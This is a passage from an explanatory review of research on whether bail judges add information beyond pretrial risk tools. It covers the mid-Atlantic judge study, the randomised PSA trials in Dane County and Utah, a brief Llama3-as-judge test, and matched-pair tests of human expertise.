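Most people would be on both lists. If 900 of the 1,000 are on both, and 140 of those commit misconduct, the whole difference comes from the remaining 100 on each list. Among the 100 whom only the judge would release, 44 commit misconduct. Among the 100 whom only the algorithm would release, 20 would have. The overall rates can therefore be fairly close even when the rates differ greatly in the cases on which judge and algorithm disagree.

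We can observe the 44 because the judge released those people, but not the 20, because she jailed the people the algorithm would have released in their place.

### Estimating the missing outcomes

To fill this gap, Angelova and colleagues used data from the other judges. Say we want to know what would happen if the court released everyone with a score at or below some cut-off. Judges on the same shifts receive similar defendants, so the average risk of defendants in this group is the same for every judge. If one judge had released all of her defendants in the group, her results would give us the answer directly.

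Few judges release everyone, but many come close. For each judge, the researchers plotted the share of these defendants she released and the share of those released who committed misconduct. They fitted a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Repeating this for other cut-offs gave them an estimate of the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, had used random assignment in a similar way to estimate the average risk of black and white defendants in New York.

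For the people the tool recommended releasing, the line gives a misconduct rate of 13.8%, with a standard error of 0.8 points. For all defendants it gives 14.7%, with a standard error of 1.0. (The true value is usually within two standard errors of an estimate.)

In this city, judges who released about 70% of defendants had roughly the same misconduct rate among those released as judges who released 95%. If all judges ranked defendants in the same way, the stricter ones would release only the safest people and have less misconduct among them. The stricter judges jailed many more people but did not seem to be choosing the risky ones.

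### Most judges did worse than the tool

The misconduct rate among defendants the judges released averaged about 15.9%, and it would have been about 13.5% under the algorithm at the same release rates. The gap of 2.4 percentage points is the same as in the example, although both rates are lower. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better.

The published figures also show roughly where the gap came from. The table gives numbers per 1,000 defendants, and its misconduct rates are calculated from the averages.

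| Tool's recommendation | Defendants | Released by judges | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 845 | 744 | 14% |
| Detain | 155 | 84 | 29% |

The judges released 84 people whom the tool would have jailed, and about 24 of them committed misconduct. They also jailed 101 people whom the tool would have released. If the court had followed the tool and released all 845 people in the first row, an estimated 13.8% of them, or about 117, would have committed misconduct. The 744 whom the judges released account for about 107 of these, which leaves about ten among the 101 they jailed. That estimate could easily be off by a dozen, but there is no sign that the low scorers in jail were riskier than those the judges released. If something in the reports alarmed the judges about these people, it does not seem to have predicted misconduct.

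Angelova and colleagues also compared the judges with a court that releases the same share of defendants at random. They estimate that 69% of judges did worse than that. Per 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom about 132 committed misconduct. Releasing 830 at random would lead to about 122 cases. (Releasing everyone would lead to about 147, so detention did prevent some misconduct, but no more than jailing people by lottery would have.)

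The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool has a standard error of 6.1 points, so the true share is probably at least 78%. The estimate that 69% did worse than chance is much less certain. Its standard error is 14.1 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of the judges.

The study measures whether judges' overrides improved their decisions, not whether their opinions added information to the score. Someone might still be able to combine the judges' opinions with the score better than the judges did.

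### Differences in skill

Results for a single judge are noisy, so some would look better than others by luck alone. To check for this, Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict how far the judge's misconduct rate would be above the algorithm's in the later half. Among the 54 judges with enough cases, each extra point in the predicted gap went with an extra 0.69 points in the actual gap, on average. This is unlikely to be luck, so some judges do choose better than others, but the size of the effect is uncertain (the standard error is 0.27).

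The better judges are hard to identify from the outside. The researchers found no clear relationship between skill and a judge's experience, gender, race, political party or law degree, or with having been a prosecutor. Better judges overrode the tool about as often as other judges. Only a past career in law enforcement was related to skill, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. That result is only just statistically significant, and because eight characteristics were tested, it could well be a coincidence.

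Individual results were too uncertain for the researchers to identify the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm. Instead, they put a judge in the low-skill group if there was at least a 90% probability that she did worse than the algorithm, and everyone else in the high-skill group. A judge who was 85% likely to be worse would therefore count as high-skill. The high-skill group's misconduct rate was still 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above it. Since the average across all judges was 2.4 points above the algorithm's rate, the high-skill group must have handled about a fifth of the cases.

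### What the better judges did differently

High-skill and low-skill judges treated the recorded facts in almost the same way. They had similar release rates at every score, and for defendants with the same score they gave similar extra weight to facts such as being on probation. The difference in their results therefore probably comes from what they use besides the tool's facts.

Angelova and colleagues tested this with imitation judges like the one in New York. They trained one model on the decisions of the high-skill judges and another on those of the low-skill judges, using only the facts that the tool had. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the tool. The low-skill judges did worse than the model trained on their decisions, as the New York judges had, but the high-skill judges did better than theirs. Departing from habit improved the high-skill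 judges' decisions, as we would expect if they had useful private information and little noise.

It is less clear what that information was. The researchers coded much of the other material in the reports, including homelessness, missing telephone numbers and the pretrial officers' warnings, and retrained the models. The high-skill imitation improved only slightly, and most of the judges' advantage remained unexplained. This is puzzling because the judges usually decided from the same reports. They may have noticed details in the charge descriptions that the coding missed, or combined facts in ways the models did not learn. Some of the advantage may also be luck, since the researchers used the same cases to sort the judges and to measure the difference between them.

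The weaker judges had private information but gave too much weight to the wrong parts of it. They were more reluctant than the high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which is a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or whose report contained a warning, both of which do predict misconduct.

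In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges said they paid more attention than the others to mental health, drug use and money when deciding whether to set bail, and less to demographic facts such as race. Both differences are of borderline statistical significance, and judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately.

### Reactions to an unrelated crime

Angelova and colleagues also looked for an event that would affect judges strongly but give them almost no information about the next defendant. They chose hearings in which someone already on pretrial release came back to court accused of homicide or another very serious violent crime. Such cases are rare, and usually a different judge had released the person.

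Over the next four shifts, judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points. The effect was largest in the second shift and had disappeared by the fourth. It was concentrated among low-risk defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Release rates fell by 10.0 points for non-white defendants and 0.7 points for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants hardly changed, which suggests that the judges had not become better at spotting risk, but the estimate of that change is very imprecise.

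The release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for low-skill judges and rose by 0.2 for high-skill judges. Each figure has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is not quite statistically significant by the usual standard. There is good evidence that judges in general overreact to such cases, but weaker evidence that high-skill judges do not.

This is an example of the noise that an imitation judge removes. The judge has just learned information that the algorithm lacks, which makes her decisions worse.

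### How much depends on the assumptions

The comparison treats judges as trying only to prevent misconduct, which fits this city's law because bail judges there may consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge might still care more about new crimes than about missed court dates, but the results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Because most of the misconduct was re-arrest, the evidence from this city bears more directly on whether people can improve on a prediction of re-arrest than the main New York results, which concern missed court dates.

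Judges might also want to be more lenient with some groups of defendants. The researchers repeated the analysis separately by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also checked whether the weaker judges were giving up accuracy to reduce racial disparities. About a third of all judges had smaller disparities than the algorithm, but these tended to be the more accurate judges. These checks can't rule out leniency for reasons that nobody recorded. A judge who releases a risky defendant because his mother is dying would still appear to have predicted badly.

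The extrapolation seems fairly safe because judges released 83% of defendants on average, so the line does not have to extend very far. The result depends heavily on random assignment, though. Without it, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about everyone in jail, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. In a more cautious version, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or the worst about the few remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

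I am less confident in the estimate that 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. That is about six of the 62 judges, and the data are too noisy to identify them. Given the standard error, the true share could be close to zero or above 20%. The main method assumes that skill follows a bell curve, which will nearly always put a few judges ahead of the algorithm. A more flexible method gave 8%, which is reassuring, but it relies on the same 62 judges.

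Some of those judges may also have done better only because the tool is simple. A judge can beat a crude points system by making better use of age and criminal record, without any private information. When Angelova and colleagues replaced the tool with a machine-learning model like Kleinberg's, using the same facts, the share of judges who did better fell to 5%, though that change is within the margin of error.

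The best judges' results may also be due to the release conditions they chose. High-skill judges were less likely to set money bail and more likely to order drug treatment, supervision or no contact with a victim. If those conditions prevent misconduct, a judge who uses them well will have good results even if she can't predict who would otherwise be re-arrested. Angelova and colleagues interpret the conditions as a sign that these judges understood defendants' needs, which is plausible. If so, part of what they call skill is knowing what helps, and a rule against overrides would not necessarily stop judges from using that knowledge, since they could follow every recommendation to release and still choose the conditions.

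All 62 judges had the tool throughout the period, so the study can't show whether seeing the score improved their decisions. They may have done worse than the algorithm but better than they would have without the score. Testing this requires comparing their decisions with those in similar cases where the judge does not see the score, as in the randomised trials in Wisconsin and Utah.

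## Randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment in Wisconsin and Utah

Researchers can test whether a risk score improves real bail decisions by showing it to the judge in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the rest. Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab and its partners have run such trials of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four Utah counties. Both places used the same scores, but the tool's recommendations were harsher than Dane County's decisions and far more lenient than Utah's.

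### Odd and even case numbers

In Dane County, a clerk numbered the cases as they came in. Staff calculated the PSA for everyone, but gave a printout to the judge and the lawyers on both sides only when the case number ended in an even digit. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers collected two years of records on each person. Prosecutors could not steer a case into one group by choosing its number, and Imai and colleagues report that people in the two groups had similar backgrounds.

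A commissioner makes the decisions at these hearings, though most of the papers say "judge". Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describe hearings of three to seven minutes, with 20 to 40 people on a typical afternoon. Even without the PSA printout, the commissioner reads the affidavit, hears from both lawyers and can look up the person's record on a courtroom computer. If the prosecutor agrees to a signature bond, the commissioner normally orders one. "Human alone" in this trial therefore means a commissioner informed by a whole hearing, and the trial tests what the PSA adds to that.

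### Small shifts toward the recommendation

The October 2024 preprint of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues, analyses 1,891 first arrests, around 40% of the trial's cases. The commissioner had the printout in 948 of these and not in the other 943.

| Recommendation | Commissioner's decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
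| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

The commissioner's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the PSA and 24.5% with it, a drop of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). The paper's statement that the judge went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases refers to hearings where the commissioner had not seen the PSA, so only the 24.5% is strictly an override rate. As in the Pennsylvania experiment, most of the agreement with the tool would have existed without it.

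The PSA changed who had to post cash bail but hardly changed how many people did. The commissioner required cash bail from 238 of the 943 people without a PSA printout and 243 of the 948 with one. Greiner and colleagues, using an overlapping set of early cases, found that the type and amount of bail varied less from case to case when the commissioner had the printout. In their first analysis of the trial, Imai and colleagues also saw hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-scoring men, with little effect on racial differences.

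### Comparing errors that nobody can see

Decisions can become more uniform without becoming more accurate. In this trial, a false negative is a signature bond followed by a re-arrest, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been re-arrested on a signature bond. Because of selective labels, the records show only the false negatives.

We can still compare the two groups because people were assigned to them at random. Let T be the share of people who would not be re-arrested if they got a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond, in which case the records show no re-arrest, or gets cash bail, which is a false positive. So the share of false positives is T minus the share released on a signature bond without a re-arrest. T is unknown, but random assignment should make it about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when we subtract one group's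 share of false positives from the other's.

The counts in the first analysis by Imai and colleagues, from a slightly earlier version of the data, show how this works.

| | Without the PSA (943) | With the PSA (948) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then re-arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no re-arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

False negatives were 1.1 percentage points lower with the PSA. The share of people released without a re-arrest was 0.7 points higher, so false positives must have been 0.7 points lower. Total errors were 1.7 points lower after rounding, but the margin of error on these raw counts is about seven points either way. The later analysis, which adjusts for each person's age, record and other recorded facts, also found no statistically significant change in either kind of error. The PSA could have improved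 or worsened the decisions by a few points, but an effect of that size could go undetected in this sample.

The researchers also checked whether the printout led to better overrides, and found no clear improvement. Among people for whom the tool advised cash bail, for example, they asked whether commissioners who had seen that advice were better at picking out those who could safely be released on a signature bond.

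This method assumes that the PSA can affect re-arrest only through the bail decision, and Dane County did not quite meet that condition. According to Greiner and colleagues, the county's pretrial services office normally used the tool's recommended level of supervision for people in the PSA group and its own judgment for everyone else. If supervision affects behaviour, two similar people with signature bonds might have behaved differently because they were in different groups. Commissioners may also have applied what they learned from the printouts to cases without one, which would make the PSA's effect look smaller than it was.

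### The tool on its own

No group in the trial had its bail set by the tool alone. The researchers could still compute the tool's recommendation for every case, but they can only partly determine what would have happened if the county had followed it, again because of selective labels.

In 943 cases, the commissioner had no printout from the tool. The tool's recommendation matched the commissioner's decision in 659 of them, so both made the same errors there. The tool would have required cash bail from 195 people who got signature bonds, and the records show which of them the police re-arrested. It would also have given signature bonds to 89 people from whom the commissioner required cash bail, but nobody knows how they would have behaved on signature bonds.

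The researchers therefore calculate a range, from the case where none of the 89 would have been re-arrested on a signature bond to the case where all of them would. With this group alone, the range for each kind of error is 9.4 percentage points wide, since 89 is 9.4% of 943. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains how the researchers narrow the range by also using the group with printouts, in which some similar people did get signature bonds.

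The tool's share of false positives was clearly higher than the commissioner's, even on the assumption most favourable to the tool, that none of the 89 would have been re-arrested. On that assumption, the tool would have avoided 89 needless demands for bail, but it would have made a needless demand of everyone among the 195 whom the police did not re-arrest. It could only break even if the police re-arrested at least 106 of the 195, or 54%. The re-arrest rate among all the people with signature bonds was about 30%. The rate among the 195 was presumably higher, but not high enough for the tool to break even. There was no clear difference in false negatives.

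For re-arrest, the commissioner is clearly preferable to the tool only if one needless demand for bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as one re-arrest after release. At lower ratios, including 1, where the two errors count equally, the data don't show which is better. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100. The claim in the paper's abstract that replacing the judge with the tool gives worse classification is therefore a little too strong for re-arrest.

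The preprint also gives the same threshold as 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent re-arrests. Missed court dates may be the fairer test of a Dane County commissioner. Under Wisconsin law, bail should be only as high as needed to make the person return to court, and the county told Greiner and colleagues that commissioners mainly considered the risk of a missed court date when choosing between cash bail and a signature bond.

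### A harsher cut-off

The tool recommended cash bail for 344 of the 943 people, and the commissioner required it for 238. Most arrestees are not re-arrested, so a policy that requires bail for 106 more people will usually produce more false positives, however well it ranks people by risk.

Suppose the tool and the commissioner ranked everyone by risk in the same order, but the tool also flagged the next 106 people on the list. If 40% of those extra people would have been re-arrested on a signature bond, the tool would make 42 fewer false negatives and 64 more false positives. It would make 22 more errors overall, even though its ranking contained the same information about risk as the commissioner's.

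Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. The Dane County analysis has no such comparison. It evaluates the recommendations, and the county could have reduced their false positives by raising its framework's cut-offs without changing the scores. Imai and colleagues had already concluded from the early data that the recommendations might be needlessly severe unless the county considers new crimes very harmful.

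The trial is therefore good evidence against following Dane County's recommendations automatically. Commissioners may well know something the scores leave out, but the trial is much weaker evidence of that.

The researchers also looked for a simple rule, based on the three PSA scores, for when the commissioner should follow the recommendation. The best rule they found was to follow it only for people with a violence flag and fairly high scores for both missing court and new arrest. Under cautious assumptions, this rule lowered the error rate by 0.4 percentage points. A similar rule for when to show the PSA at all lowered the error rate by about one percentage point. So there was little to gain from combining the commissioner with this particular yes-or-no recommendation.

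### A language model as the judge

The same paper tests Llama3, an open language model that Meta released in April 2024. The researchers instructed it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it each person's PSA inputs, and asked it to answer 0 for release or 1 for cash bail and to explain its answer. Llama3's decisions were also harsher than the commissioner's, with more false positives in every subgroup and no clear difference in false negatives.

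The instructions were to require bail if the risks were "too high", but they did not define a threshold. The result therefore depends partly on whatever threshold the model used, as with the PSA. The model also did not have the affidavit or the lawyers' arguments. Language models have improved greatly since Llama3, so this test is a poor guide to what a current model could do, especially with the full case file.

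### The final results

In January 2024, the lab reported on the whole Dane County trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues). It again found modest shifts toward the recommendations. The table shows the decisions for people with a new-arrest score of 5, the second highest.

| Decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
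| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

These shifts had no visible effect on later outcomes. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant change in violent re-arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

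Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations and call both guesses. One is that the PSA did not classify risk well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores, and the results for new arrests were similar. Selective labels could account for part of this. If commissioners set unaffordable bail for the high scorers who worried them most, the high scorers who got out would be lower risk than their scores indicate. But about three quarters of the people in the early data got signature bonds, so selective labels probably don't explain all of it.

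The other explanation is that cash bail has very little effect on misconduct. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail, and that the rest would behave the same way under both. This estimate depends on statistical assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person under both decisions. The summary describes the effect as deterrence, but the 5% could also include people who didn't misbehave because they could not pay and stayed in jail.

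If the 5% figure is roughly right, the trial had little chance of finding an effect on re-arrest. Among people with a score of 5, the PSA moved about 13 in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If 5% of those 13 responded to bail, the change would prevent fewer than one re-arrest per 100 people. Even a tool that greatly improved the commissioners' predictions would have left the re-arrest rate almost unchanged. The re-arrest rates of 28% and 27% are therefore important for a county deciding whether the PSA is worth having, but they are weak evidence about whether it helps people predict re-arrest.

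The estimate also raises a problem for the interim analysis, which counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have been re-arrested on a signature bond. If a little over a quarter of people would be re-arrested on a signature bond, and bail would prevent this for only 5% of all people, then bail makes no difference to re-arrest for roughly four in five of the people for whom it is counted as correct. The researchers acknowledge that whether a decision is correct may depend on what would happen under each option, and that accounting for this requires stronger assumptions.

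### Judges harsher than the tool

The Utah trial, which Imai and colleagues analyse in *Triage Score*, covers 9,855 first arrests. Each defendant was randomly assigned to a group and stayed in it for any later arrests. Because Utah judges decide on paper, the PSA could not influence a lawyer's argument, and defendants could not know whether the judge had seen it. The trial excluded some people because the state's software could not read their out-of-state records.

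The tool was about as strict in Utah as in Dane County. It recommended something other than simple release for 34% of the Utah defendants whose judge had no PSA, and cash bail for 36% of people in Dane County. But Utah judges without the PSA required cash bail from about 82% of defendants, compared with about 25% for Dane County commissioners. Following the tool automatically in Utah would almost certainly have produced fewer false positives, the opposite of the result in Dane County. Whether the tool is harsher or more lenient than human decision-makers therefore depends heavily on which decision-makers it is compared with.

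Utah judges who saw the PSA made decisions more in line with it and released 23.6% of defendants without bail, while judges who did not see it released 18.3%. Based on the published figures, about 17.1% of all defendants in the PSA group were re-arrested within two years, compared with 16.3% in the other group, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Signs that judges sort people by risk

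The Utah figures may also show whether judges add information to the PSA. The judges in the table below had not seen the PSA, so they could not have copied it.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Share of cases | Re-arrested within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 13.3% | 9.8% |
| Release | Cash bail | 52.7% | 14.0% |
| Not simple release | Release | 5.0% | 17.4% |
| Not simple release | Cash bail | 29.0% | 23.1% |

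Among people the tool would have released, the police re-arrested 9.8% of those the judge released and 14.0% of those who got cash bail. Among the rest, the rates were 17.4% and 23.1%. The judge's decision therefore helps predict re-arrest in both categories, even when we already know the tool's recommendation. With this many cases, the gaps of 4.2 and 5.7 percentage points are unlikely to be due to chance. The pattern is the same for judges who saw the PSA, with rates of 11.8% and 14.8% in the first category and 15.9% and 23.9% in the second.

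The judges may have produced this gap using only facts that are already in the score, without adding information. "Release" is a coarse category that covers people with quite different scores. Suppose it contains 1,000 people with a re-arrest rate of 8% and another 1,000 with a rate of 18%, and that the two groups have different PSA scores. A judge who glances at the criminal records releases 300 of the first group and 100 of the second, choosing at random within each. The police will re-arrest 10.5% of the people she releases and 13.6% of the others. That gap is nearly as large as the real one, even though she used no information beyond what is in the scores.

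A stricter test would compare people with the same three scores, or better still the same detailed record. Judges who look up the record may notice things that the PSA's nine factors leave out, such as the kind of offence behind an old conviction, but a better formula could use those too. Only what judges learn from the affidavit would support the usual argument that judges have private information.

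Bail also affects the re-arrest figures. A person in jail cannot commit a new offence that counts in these data. If some people stayed in jail because they could not pay, their re-arrest rate understates the risk they would have posed if released, and the judges sorted people better than the table suggests. But jail can also disrupt people's lives in ways that lead to crime later, in which case bail would have created part of the gap that seems to show the judges' skill.

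### Triage scores

Imai and colleagues use the Utah trial to argue that courts need a different kind of score. They divide defendants into four types by how they would respond to bail: "safe" (no re-arrest either way), "hopeless" (re-arrest either way), "preventable" (re-arrest only after release) and "backlash" (re-arrest only after bail). A triage score would estimate the chance that a defendant belongs to each type. They work out how to evaluate decisions using these types, but do not build a triage score for courts to use.

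A risk score doesn't measure how much bail would reduce a person's chance of re-arrest. Suppose two people each have a 40% chance of re-arrest if released without bail. Cash bail would lower the first person's chance to 10% and leave the second person's at 40%. They have the same risk score, even though bail is far more useful for the first.

Let *p*₀ be a person's chance of re-arrest after release and *p*₁ the chance after cash bail. Suppose a re-arrest after release counts as a loss of 1, imposing bail as a loss of *c*, and a re-arrest despite bail as a further loss of *k*. The expected loss is then *p*₀ if the judge releases the person and *c* + *k* × *p*₁ if the judge requires bail. If *c* is 0.2 and *k* is 1, the expected loss from release is 0.40 for both people. The expected loss from bail is 0.30 for the first and 0.60 for the second, so the judge should require bail only from the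 first. Using a risk score alone amounts to setting *k* at zero, as though a re-arrest after bail did no harm. The expected loss from bail is then 0.20 for both people, and the judge should require bail from both.

A given defendant's type cannot be identified from the data. Imai and colleagues instead add up the losses from each possible outcome separately, which lets them estimate a policy's average loss without sorting defendants into types. They also assume that, among defendants with the same file, the judge's choice is unrelated to how the defendants would behave. This is plausible in Utah because the researchers obtained the affidavits and other material that the judges saw, and used a language model to turn the text into data. But because of this assumption, they cannot test whether judges know anything beyond the file.

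Whether Utah's judges did better with the PSA depends on how bad imposing bail is compared with a re-arrest. In the simplest case, a re-arrest is equally bad whatever the judge decided, and the trial's totals are enough to make the comparison. Per 100 defendants, judges with the PSA required bail from 5.3 fewer people, and there were about 0.8 more re-arrests. Judges therefore did better with the PSA if imposing bail on one person is more than about one sixth as bad as one re-arrest. The difference in re-arrests may be due to chance, so the true break-even ratio could be anywhere from zero to about 0.4.

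In the paper's more elaborate comparisons, the PSA also generally looks better when bail is considered more harmful. These comparisons add a penalty for decisions a judge would regret, such as requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A small penalty favours judges with the PSA, since they required less bail. A larger one shrinks that advantage, because it also applies to releasing people whom bail would have kept from a new arrest. Two readers of the Utah data could therefore disagree about whether judges should see the PSA if one cares mainly about preventing re-arrests and the other mainly about avoiding needless bail.

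## Why the cases give different answers

The studies in the earlier sections differ in who made the judgements, what those people knew and how the researchers defined success. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Who judged | Saw the score? | Private information? | Feedback? | Outcome | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dressel and Farid | Online workers | No | No | After each case | Re-arrest within two years | Share correct |
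| Tan and colleagues | The same workers | No | No | After each case | Re-arrest within two years | AUC of the combined scores |
| Lin and colleagues | Online workers | No | No | Some groups | Re-arrest, violent re-arrest or return to incarceration | Share correct, AUC |
| Green and Chen | Online workers | Most groups | Race and gender only | One group | Re-arrest or missed court | Brier score |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Online workers | Yes, after 14 cases | No | First 14 cases | Re-arrest within three years | Share correct, AUC |
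| Portela and colleagues | Online workers, data scientists, prison staff | Most groups | No | Three practice cases | Return to prison for a violent crime | AUC |
| New York City | Bail judges | No | Yes | Rarely | Missed court | Missed court dates at an equal detention rate |
| Mid-Atlantic city | Bail judges | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Re-arrest or missed court | Misconduct at an equal release rate |
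| Dane County | Commissioners | In half the cases | Yes | Rarely | Re-arrest, missed court | Number of wrong decisions |
| Utah | Bail judges | In randomly chosen cases | Yes, on paper | Rarely | Re-arrest within two years | Combined cost of bail and re-arrest |

Private information, shown in its own column, explains much of the difference between the cases. By design, people in the experiments had none. They saw only recorded facts that a formula could also use, and they mostly did worse than the tool, and at best about as well.

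In the courts, where judges did have private information, algorithms mostly did better than the judges in New York and the mid-Atlantic city, but not in Dane County. Much of this difference comes from how the studies measured performance (last column). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the Dane County study, counts errors, which depend on both what people know and how strict they are. The other two studies compare judges and algorithms at equal strictness.

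Even at equal strictness, a judge who does worse than the algorithm may still know something useful. To find out, we have to look at defendants the algorithm does not distinguish between.

### Swapping judgements between matched people

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test of whether a human adds information to an algorithm's inputs. Let X be all the information about a person available to the algorithm. If the human adds no information to X, then among people with the same X, the human's judgements are unrelated to the outcomes. Swapping the judgements for two such people should therefore make no difference.

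The test pairs people whose X is identical or nearly so. For each pair, a computer has a 50% chance of swapping the two judgements. It then counts the errors across all pairs, and repeats the swapping and counting, say, 1,000 times. If the real judgements contain fewer errors than almost all of the shuffled versions, the human probably knew something that X leaves out.

Suppose Forecaster A's 100 defendants from the opening example share the same record as well as the same score. She flagged 50 of them, and the police re-arrested 28 of those and 12 of the other 50. If we pair the 100 defendants at random, we get 50 pairs.

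- In about 25 pairs, A gave both people the same answer, so a swap changes nothing.
- In about 11, she flagged only one person, but the police re-arrested both or neither. She made one error, and a swap leaves one error.
- In about 11, the police re-arrested only the person she flagged. A swap adds two errors.
- In about 3, the police re-arrested only the person she did not flag. A swap removes two errors.

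Only the last 14 pairs matter, and they split 11 to 3 in A's favour. Coin flips would produce a split at least that good about 3% of the time, so A probably knew something. For Forecaster B, whose flags carried no information, the pairs that matter would split about 6 to 6.

A swap never changes how many people the forecaster flags, so nobody can do better or worse on this test just by being strict or lenient. With yes-or-no judgements, the result is also the same whatever weight we give to false positives and false negatives.

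Alur and colleagues tried the test on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The doctors had to decide whom to admit to hospital. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, rates such patients on nine facts, including pulse and blood pressure. The doctors admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% went on to need urgent treatment or have another bad outcome. Their decisions were right 55% of the time, while admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time.

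The doctors would have lost badly in a contest of the kind Meehl studied. But the researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2, which is very strong evidence that the doctors were using information beyond those facts. For example, they may have asked about blood thinners, which the formula ignores and which make bleeding more dangerous.

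The other 956 pairs were uninformative, so the test needs a lot of data. A court that ran it on a few hundred cases could easily fail to detect knowledge that people really have.

The test is also much harder to run in a court than in a hospital. The hospital researchers could check whether patients sent home died or came back within 30 days, and for those admitted, a different specialist usually decided on treatment. In court, if a judge jails one of two matched defendants and releases the other, only the released defendant can be re-arrested. Any re-arrest in such a pair would therefore count against the judge, however good her judgement was.

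The test is also harder to interpret when the judgement is an action that may change the outcome. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to academic advisers at Georgia State University, who used software that flagged struggling students. For five kinds of advice, the advisers' choices were related to students' later grades or persistence, even among students who looked alike in the data. The advisers may have known who needed which advice, or the advice may have worked for anyone who received it, so passing the test is necessary for this kind of expertise but does not prove it. Cash bail raises the same problem.

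### Groups that no model can separate

Few people match exactly on every fact a formula uses. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the emergency patients by the formula's nine facts and got 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Sorting by the score gives much larger groups but supports a weaker conclusion, because the doctors might only be using the nine facts better than the formula does. The Utah re-arrest figures have this weakness.

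Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose something in between. We first choose a class of models that a court could realistically use, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. A group of people is "indistinguishable" if, within the group, every model in that class makes predictions that are at most very weakly related to the outcome. Formally, |Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group for every model *f* in the class, where α is a small tolerance. The people in the group may have different records, but those differences barely help any of the models predict who will be re-arrested.

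Within each of these groups, we check whether the human's judgement is related to the outcome. If so, we use past cases to turn the judgement into a forecast. Otherwise, the fitted weight on the judgement is zero, and everyone in the group gets the same forecast.

Alur and colleagues prove that, in each group, this lowers the average squared error by at least 4 × Cov(H, Y)² compared with any model in the class, to within 2α. We can check this on Forecaster A. She flagged half of the defendants and the police re-arrested 40%, so if her flags were unrelated to re-arrest, 20% of defendants would be both flagged and re-arrested. In fact 28% were, so the covariance is 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08, and 4 × 0.08² is about 0.026. Her flags lowered the Brier score by the same amount in the original example, from 0.24 to 0.214.

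The researchers applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading image models as the class. Radiologists were no better overall than the models at spotting a collapsed lung. But all eight models predicted a collapsed lung for 148 of the X-rays, so their predictions could not show which of those patients actually had one. In that group, one radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the patients without a collapsed lung and caught 84% of those with one.

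These radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information. They added information by using something in the images that the models did not use. In principle, the same could happen with re-arrest if people recognized something in a criminal record that a simple points system does not capture. Whether people add information would then depend on the model, because their knowledge might add to the PSA but not to a larger model given the same record.

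The method could suit courts because it produces few groups. For the emergency patients, Alur and colleagues used trees with at most three levels to sort more than 5,000 combinations of facts into seven groups. The PSA also has nine factors, most with only a few possible values.

### What the information is worth

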